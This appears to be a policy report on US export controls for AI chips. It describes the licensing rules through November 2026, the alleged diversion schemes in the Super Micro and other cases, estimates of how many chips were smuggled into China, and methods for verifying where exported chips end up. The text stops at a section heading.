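# Trustless verification of exported AI chips: enforcing export controls against transshipment and diversion

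## What the export rules forbid and what has to be checked

Export controls are government rules on which goods may go to which countries, buyers and uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to AI chips. These are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that are used to train and run large AI models and are powerful enough to cross a threshold in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. A company that wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted destination must apply to BIS for a licence. BIS announces in advance whether it will review such applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case.

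The reasons for the rules are partly military. KPMG (2022), explaining the first rule to its clients, listed military decision-making, weapons design and surveillance among the uses of the controlled products. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, including civilian ones. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that the US government has never decided whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. The choice affects enforcement, because some leakage is tolerable if the aim is to slow a rival but not if it is to impose a hard cap.

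### How a chip reaches a data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three routes from there to the customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which mount the chips in finished machines. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world.

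Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a distributor or reseller further down this chain does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. BIS requires exporters to ask about warning signs in a transaction and forbids them from deliberately avoiding information. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but BIS can go no further than civil penalties on its own. A criminal case requires the Justice Department, an indictment and usually an extradition, and tracing the goods through a foreign company's books may require help from that company's government.

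### Export, reexport, transfer, diversion

The export rules distinguish exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export includes any actual shipment out of the United States, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*. A reexport includes a shipment from one foreign country to another, according to CustomsMobile's text of *§ 734.14*. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), so the chip need not move.

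| Term | Example | Lawful without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Export: out of the United States | A server of H100s goes from Texas to a German company in Frankfurt | Normally yes |
| Reexport: from one foreign country to another | The German company sends the server on to Kazakhstan | No, Kazakhstan is on the licence list |
| In-country transfer: new user or use, same country | A Malaysian firm sells a server to another Malaysian firm, still in its rack | Not since 19 November 2026 |
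| Transshipment: sending goods through an intermediate country | A server bound for Tokyo passes through a warehouse in Seoul | Yes, if the final delivery is lawful |
| Diversion: to a place, user or use outside the authorisation | A server with a licence for a Malaysian data centre ends up in Shenzhen | Never |

None of the first three acts is forbidden in itself. Whether an act needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use, and a change in any of these can make a lawful shipment unlawful.

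The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. American law can therefore apply to a chip that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia without entering the United States. A chip covered by the rule stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026).

### Which chips count

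BIS sorts controlled goods by code. Code 3A090 covers chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the strongest data-centre chips, while 3A090.b covers less powerful ones that are suitable for training large AI systems, according to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023). A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Codes ending in ".z" cover products that BIS lists elsewhere for another function, such as encryption, but that have the same computing abilities.

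The measure of a chip's power is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Operations on longer numbers take more work, so multiplying speed by bit length makes rates at different precisions comparable. An H100 in its usual server version performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800 (1,979 × 8). It performs about half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS counts the lower rate.

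A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A second test uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Under the licensing instructions on CustomsMobile, the TPP of a shipment or data centre is the sum of its chips' TPPs, so a server with eight H100s comes to about 127,000.

### The rules from 2022 to November 2026

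The rule of 7 October 2022, aimed mainly at China, controlled advanced chips and the computers that contain them. It did not cover chips whose links to neighbouring chips were slow enough, however fast they computed, and it did little about third countries.

BIS addressed both in October 2023. It dropped link speed as a criterion and added performance density, to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. It also extended the licence requirement to more than forty countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) connects this extension to China's use of transshipment points. BIS presumed approval for most of the added countries, but denial for Macau and Country Group D:5,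 the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and, for these purposes, Hong Kong.

Under the 2023 rule, a business also needs a licence to obtain controlled chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another D:5 country. This includes a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were not on the list of destinations, and a buyer there with no visible Chinese parent could order H100s without a licence.

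The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have replaced this patchwork with worldwide licensing. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), it sorted countries into three tiers and added controls on some AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the deadline for companies to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which of its provisions still bound them, particularly those that restated older BIS guidance.

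An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 made the rescission formal. It also restored the older requirements for the 2023 countries and added a licence requirement for controlled chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS named these five because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among companies that the government has approved in advance.

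For the five countries, BIS reviews applications case by case, considering factors that include the quality of the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates with BIS. But no licence is needed under this provision if the final recipient or user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there. An American cloud company can therefore keep filling a data centre in Malaysia, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. These must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. National Law Review's list of the required items does not include serial numbers. If that list is complete, BIS will learn from the reports how many chips went to whom, but will not be able to use them to identify individual chips.

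BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so some of these rules may still change. A conditional 30-day grace period covers certain shipments that were already on their way.

### H200 sales to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory, meets both limits.

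The conditions are demanding. The total shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers for domestic use, and American orders may not be delayed. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. Tang and Tran point out that because the chips enter the country for testing, the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff on them. The Chinese recipient must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who its own customers are, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. Tang and Tran cite estimates that the policy could allow Chinese buyers to obtain just under a million H200s.

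The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Reexports to China still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia. BIS might therefore license an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in Beijing but would probably refuse one for the same company's data centre in Malaysia.

Deliveries of H200s to China have been small and have now stopped. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also holding deliveries back. Those made in August needed Chinese import licences, which were issued case by case, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold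 China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries Reuters reporting, says that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong until Beijing lets them onto the mainland.

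As of early December 2026, the American policy stands, but Nvidia is not using it. An H200 in a Chinese data centre may be licensed or contraband, and its location alone does not show which, so a checker has to match that particular chip to a particular licence. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are easier to check because Washington never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell them to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

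### Where it is, who controls it, who uses it for what

A verifier is whoever checks a claim about a chip, which may be BIS, the manufacturer, an exporter or an outside auditor. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as getting the information needed to determine, with high confidence, whether someone has violated the controls, and divide it into verifying a chip's location, user and use. The rules above give a verifier reason to check all three.

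Verifying a chip's location requires evidence tied to the physical device, such as an inspector's reading of its serial number or a signal whose travel time limits how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, focuses on location.

Determining who controls a chip requires company records, contracts and ownership information, and these documents can be in order even when the actual arrangement is not. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company near Beijing that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found its registered office empty. Corporate records connected its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. Even a perfect location check on its chips would not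 have resolved that suspicion. The American exception in the five-country rule depends on the same kind of evidence because it is based on who the ultimate parent company is.

The last question, who uses the chip and for what, is the hardest to answer from outside. The data centre's operator holds the evidence in its customer files and its records of how much computing each customer got. Avellar and Grunewald rate three ways of checking location as highly effective, but they rate no way of checking users or uses above medium.

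Suppose BIS has licensed a server for a Malaysian company's data centre. If a reseller moves it to Shenzhen, a location check can expose the move. If the company instead sells the server to a Chinese-owned buyer without moving it, the location check gives the same result as before, and only ownership records show the change. If the company keeps the server but rents it over the network to a firm in Beijing, neither the location nor the owner changes. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for such rentals above a certain scale, but a verifier needs to know who the operator's customers are to detect them.

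## How restricted chips are diverted, and how many

In the diversion cases American prosecutors have brought so far, the chips physically moved, and most of the schemes allegedly followed a similar pattern. A company with no obvious tie to China buys the servers and takes delivery in a country where it may lawfully have them. Someone then repacks the servers and ships them to China.

### From the order to the missing buyer

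The buyer is usually a front company, set up mainly to place the order and hide who wants the goods. It tells the seller that the end user is itself or another firm outside China. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes a Florida case in which four people allegedly bought Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs, which include its AI chips) through a company called Janford Realtor, with money wired from China. Prosecutors say that Janford had never completed a property deal, according to *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026). The control at this stage is the seller's customer check, in which the seller searches lists of restricted parties for the buyer's name and asks what the chips are for. A new front company can pass this check because it isn't on any list and the seller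 is relying on the buyer's own account of how the chips will be used.

The goods then often do travel to the declared country. Before the November 2026 rule, BIS usually had no application to review for a sale to Malaysia or Singapore, and American customs officers saw crates declared with the correct next destination but a false final one. Since November, BIS has received an application for most such sales, but an applicant can still lie about the end user.

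Next, a logistics company repacks the servers, removes or changes their markings and sends them on. Only the third country's customs service can stop this shipment, and it has little reason to open a box whose papers describe ordinary goods. China does not stop it, since selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there.

When an inspector or supplier asks to see the servers, the buyer may no longer exist. A small front company can close, so that any fine or blacklisting falls on a defunct company while the brokers set up another. A buyer that wants more deliveries has a harder problem because it must keep up the appearance of a legitimate customer with real servers.

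Customer checks sometimes work. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* describes a scheme in which the chip manufacturer could not verify the stated end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 one of the three accused men tried to order 500 servers through another Thai company and failed again. The FBI made the first arrest almost two years later.

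### The Super Micro indictment

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, a California server builder. Prosecutors in Manhattan filed the indictment under seal on 17 March 2026, and it became public two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was a senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who was general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

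According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Many of the servers went from American assembly lines to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1. A logistics company then put them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. To get Super Micro's internal approval for each allocation, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user.

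Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often give this total as the amount smuggled, but prosecutors specify an amount only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth was diverted. They also allege that Company-1 had no room to store or use the servers it was buying, and that most of them went to China. The total diverted is therefore probably well above $510 million and could approach $2.5 billion.

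In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team audited the warehouse where its customer, Company-1, supposedly kept the servers, and recorded 2,107 of them, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say that the real servers were already in China and that the auditors had counted "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical replicas. The defendants allegedly had thousands of these staged over the course of the scheme. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports the allegation that one auditor was away from the warehouse, enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense, while Sun sent him photographs and videos of the replicas.

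The Commerce Department then scheduled its own inspection for 19 December 2025. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving serial-number stickers onto boxes and replicas. Sun allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from Company-1's law firm. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that he pleaded guilty to an obstruction count and allegedly also made false statements to a Commerce officer.

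If the allegations are true, Super Micro's controls failed partly because the people they were supposed to constrain outranked the people who ran them. The company also had a strong commercial reason to keep Company-1 as a customer. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), Company-1 accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to three counts of conspiracy and to obstructing justice. He must give prosecutors information and testimony if they want it, and a judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang is in Taiwan and has not appeared. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

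### The Houston and Los Angeles cases

In December 2025 prosecutors in Houston announced they had broken up a network dealing in H100s and H200s. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty on 10 October. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of the chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That total includes attempted exports. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that the government seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs, and the research organisation Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China, worth roughly $50 million at $25,000 to $30,000 each.

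In this case, workers at an American warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a nonexistent brand before the chips left the United States. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan with conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI firm. Both had pleaded not guilty when The Wire China described the case in 2026. The government announced the charges on the same day it said it would allow sales to China of the H200, one of the smuggled models.

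The case against Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles and was arrested on 1 October 2026, involves a larger sum, more than $300 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) lists three counts against him, all still allegations. He allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for users in Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight companies there to send them to China. The FBI says he sold to the Chinese government.

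According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui's side bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. Prosecutors also cite more than $176 million that Earthmade received in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. The emails and bank records showed where the servers had gone, but investigators needed about two years after these payments to secure an indictment.

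### How many chips reached China

Court cases cover only the smuggling that someone noticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the rest. Its results are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same number of 8-bit operations per second. The roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case, about half of them newer B200s, come to about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers rent. It combines two separate calculations, one of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and one of chips on sale in China.

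The calculation from diversion cases starts with a list of allegations from 2024 and 2025, which adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine tenths of this comes from the Super Micro case and from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that BIS has since blacklisted. Epoch AI then makes two corrections:

total smuggled = alleged amount × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of all smuggling that has come to light

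The first correction lowers the total, because allegations can be false and missing chips may not have gone to China. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion for Super Micro, and between zero and 50,000 missing chips for Megaspeed. The second correction raises the total by much more, because Epoch AI's median guess is that only about 25 per cent of smuggling has been detected. It bases this guess on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than is usual for illicit trade because catching a repeat smuggler also reveals earlier shipments.

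The estimated total depends heavily on that guess about the detection rate. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived. If 80 per cent of smuggling has come to light, the true total is under 190,000. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate in its main text, but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

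The resale-market calculation multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. Journalists could find the vendors because the vendors operate fairly openly and want customers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. The simulation rarely combines such extremes, but the spread shows how little anyone knows about the size of a typical vendor. For April to July 2025, when Washington also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, Epoch AI allows for much larger vendors. The Financial Times had reported that one vendor sold about $400 million worth of chips.

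| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from the resale market | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

These figures agree reasonably well, but they are not independent. Several cases appear on both of Epoch AI's lists, and the resale model follows an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk also built on that earlier work. Averaging the two calculations narrows the combined interval, which is more likely to be somewhat too narrow than too wide.

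Other evidence makes a very small total hard to believe. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers claimed stock that implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites reporters who interviewed members of eight smuggling networks. Each network offered evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

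Trade statistics can reveal possible diversion without relying on information from smugglers or prosecutors. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, because exporters in Malaysia have good reason to declare the servers as something else, while importers in China have no need to hide them from Chinese customs. The gap does not prove smuggling, though, since two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit.

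### Nvidia's account

By contrast, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, a position he held for years, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. By October 2026 the company was calling the amount diverted "negligible". Congress had scheduled Huang for a House session on 1 December 2026 and a Senate hearing on export controls on 3 December. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to Huang and the board.

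Nvidia's main argument is that smuggling is impractical. Huang has pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system, one of its largest products, weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and will not fit in a backpack. A spokesman told Maruccia that data centres are too complex to build easily from smuggled parts, and that the company neither supports nor repairs restricted products. That complexity and lack of support presumably make smuggled chips less useful. But freight companies can carry a system that heavy, and Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that buyers still want them.

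Even if both sides accepted the same number, they would still partly disagree about whether it is "negligible", because that also depends on what it is compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which a company with Nvidia's sales might well call small. The same chips make up a third of China's AI computing power, which the controls are meant to limit.

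The number of diverted chips that nobody has caught is still unknown. Liaw's trial, if there is one, may establish how many of Company-1's servers went to China, but it cannot establish how many other such companies there are. To look beyond the known cases, verifiers could draw a random sample of chips from the sales records of Nvidia and the server builders for Southeast Asia since late 2023, and look for each one at its declared site. The share missing would replace Epoch AI's guess about detection with a measurement. If almost every chip turned up, Nvidia would be right and the cases in court would account for most of the diversion. If one in ten were missing, someone would still have to find out where those had gone, since a buyer could lawfully have resold a chip within Malaysia until November 2026. Matching the serial numbers of chips on sale in China to the same records would help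 trace them.

Nobody has published such a study. After two guilty pleas, the claim that there is no evidence of diversion is no longer tenable. On present evidence, a total in the hundreds of thousands of chips seems more likely than one in the tens of thousands, but the upper half of Epoch AI's range is much less well supported.

### Why enforcement arrives late

BIS is small for the trade it polices. Its budget for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, and Congress gave it about $235 million for 2026. Company-1's purchases alone came to about thirteen times the 2025 budget. As of 2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. More money would allow more inspections and faster investigations but would not remove the legal and practical limits on what BIS can find out.

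One such limit is the "knowledge" standard for a seller's liability. BIS defines knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it infers such awareness when someone consciously disregards the facts. An investigator still has to establish what particular people believed when they made a sale. Convincing false papers rightly protect an honest seller, but a dishonest seller can also cite them as a defense. Investigating a large company is harder still, because a sales executive may know what the compliance team does not.

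The November 2026 rule shifts some of this burden for data centres that might rent computing power to Chinese companies. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, its supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, as National Law Review explains. The presumption addresses customers that refuse to answer, but it does little about front companies that lie.

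Prosecutors also cannot reach many of the people involved, because criminal cases usually depend on extradition and often on evidence held abroad. Chang remains at large almost nine months after the indictment became public.

Some governments do act against diversion. Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, so a reseller that secretly re-exports servers from Malaysia now also breaks Malaysian law. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, of which 74 allegedly entered China. BIS can press other countries through its licence reviews, but it cannot direct their customs officers or set their priorities.

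Investigators may also wait before making a case public. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment appeared. Holding shipments can stop further losses, but it does not bring back servers already running in China.

Sellers could in principle notice diversion earlier, since they know what they sold and to whom, but they normally lose track of the chips after delivery. A chip works without contacting Nvidia, and because Nvidia refuses to repair restricted products, someone who has smuggled one has no reason to get in touch. The monthly reports under the November 2026 rule record only the delivery. To find out whether a server is still in its rack a year later, a seller has to ask the owner or send someone to look.

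## Checking by documents, inspections and samples

BIS already sends people to look for some exported goods after delivery, and may check that a buyer is genuine before granting a licence. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) calls both end-use checks. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) reports that BIS made about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, nine tenths of them after shipment. That total covered controlled goods of every kind, not just chips. Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026) reports that a Commerce audit found regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

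Avellar and Grunewald describe five ways to check a chip's location without new technology. BIS, an exporter or an outside auditor could put them into practice within about a year.

| Check | Effectiveness | In use already? | Access the owner must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | In a similar form | None beyond existing papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes | Entry to the building |
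| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | In a similar form | Mainly for installation |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | In a similar form | Staff with a camera |
| Random return request | High | No | The chip itself, for some days |

The two researchers based the effectiveness ratings on their own judgement and did not test any of the methods. They imagined three kinds of opponent: a well-funded group linked to a state, a business buying through shell companies, and a broker set up to supply forbidden customers. They rated a check high if all three would find it difficult to evade, medium if a sophisticated opponent could get around it, and low if one moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone. The high rating for return requests is a prediction, because nobody has run such a programme.

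### Tracing the documents

An enforcer would start with documents, because they take little effort to check and show what an inspector should later find. The enforcer draws a random sample of chips and traces each one from the manufacturer to the exporter, the recipient and the final building. The licence, invoice, purchase order, end-use statement and electronic export filing should all list the same parties, quantities and destination. The enforcer then compares them with records of the journey, such as the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. Language models could do much of the reading, leaving staff to deal with the mismatches.

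If the documents all match, the checker knows only that they agree with each other. The check relies on the honesty of everyone who wrote them, including the buyer. An end-use certificate is essentially the buyer's statement about itself, as NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out, and a buyer who plans to divert chips will not admit it there. Packing lists can also be misleading, as one allegedly was in the Los Angeles case. A carrier's tracking data is better evidence because the carrier usually has no stake in the sale, but the data covers only the declared journey.

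The paper trail also tends to end at the first foreign resale, where American inspectors lose easy access to the records. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

### Visiting the site

Before an inspection, the company hands over its licence, shipping records, an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks. It also names the people who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers of a random sample and compare them with the company's reports to BIS. They photograph what they find and file a report that BIS can use in later licence reviews. Because of the replica servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald would also have inspectors verify their hosts' credentials, check the labels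 for tampering and test whether the equipment works. A stronger but slower check would be to power on a chip and verify its identity cryptographically.

BIS often lacks the list that inspectors need for this comparison. Its licence and export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many should be in the building today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though it does require logs and twice-yearly reports from Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres it has approved in advance. Even without a list, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the number of servers its owner has bought, as prosecutors say was true of Company-1.

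A careful inspection proves that particular working machines were in a particular building on a particular day. It requires trust in the inspectors and the list, but much less in the owner, if the inspectors choose and test the machines themselves. Advance notice weakens the evidence because it gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Avellar and Grunewald give no price per visit, but they consider inspections too costly for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

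Private firms could do some of this work. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes for-profit auditors whom BIS would accredit and oversee. Importers of certain goods would have to hire one, and the auditor would be responsible for detecting possible diversion. This would provide more inspectors than BIS can afford, but no such accreditation system exists yet. I expect any designer of the scheme would have to deal with importers' incentive to choose lenient auditors.

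 BIS would probably have to repeat some of the auditors' checks itself and withdraw accreditation from firms that miss too much.

### Watching by video

Cameras can replace some visits. Under the 2025 proposal *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors would probably point their own cameras at the chips in data centres to confirm that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already uses cameras in tamper-evident containers. UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands.

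The main risk is that an owner could replace the live feed with AI-generated video of a compliant data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras with a cryptographic certificate stored in their hardware, so that the auditor can tell which device sent the footage. Each camera would be in view of another, and laser scanners could monitor the same space, so an owner would have to fool several systems at once. But the IAEA's purpose-built cameras are not commercially available. Avellar and Grunewald found one ordinary model that seemed suitable, though they could not confirm that it embeds the location and time in its footage.

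Fixed cameras can show that nobody has moved the servers since the cameras were installed, but not that the servers were genuine to begin with, so cameras are most useful after an inspection.

In a video walkthrough, the owner's staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go. The auditor may ask them to open a particular server, show certain serial numbers or hold up a code. The method needs no installation, and auditors can use it to follow up a warning sign quickly. Unpredictable requests make it hard to pass off a recording as live video, but a code held up to the camera proves only that the video is live. The auditor still relies on the camera's metadata and whatever is recognisable in the picture to establish the location.

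### Asking for the chip

Owners would send chips to an inspector under a system of random return requests, which CNAS proposed in 2023 and Avellar and Grunewald have developed further. BIS would first need a registry of chips and their owners, who would have to report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks, BIS would draw serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send in those chips. Each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. Staff would check the chip's identity, look for tampering, confirm from the package receipt where it came from, and return the chip within a day or two. If a chip arrived late or not at all, BIS could investigate the owner, inspect the site or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

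CNAS estimated that checking chips would cost about $200 per chip, plus roughly $10.8 million a year in fixed costs, mostly for staff. The total would be about $22,000 per chip if 500 were checked a year, and about $2,400 if 5,000 were. A pilot that used existing inspection capacity could cost less than $1 million.

A genuine chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country, but it may not have been in the authorised building or in use by its registered owner. The result depends on the post's staff and on the assumption that nobody could bring the chip from China in time without being noticed. That assumption is weaker than the high rating suggests. A courier could fly a single chip from southern China to Kuala Lumpur in well under a day and hand it to a shipping company there. This would be harder for a smuggler who had already sold the chip, since the buyer would have to remove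 it from a working server and return it.

### How many chips to draw

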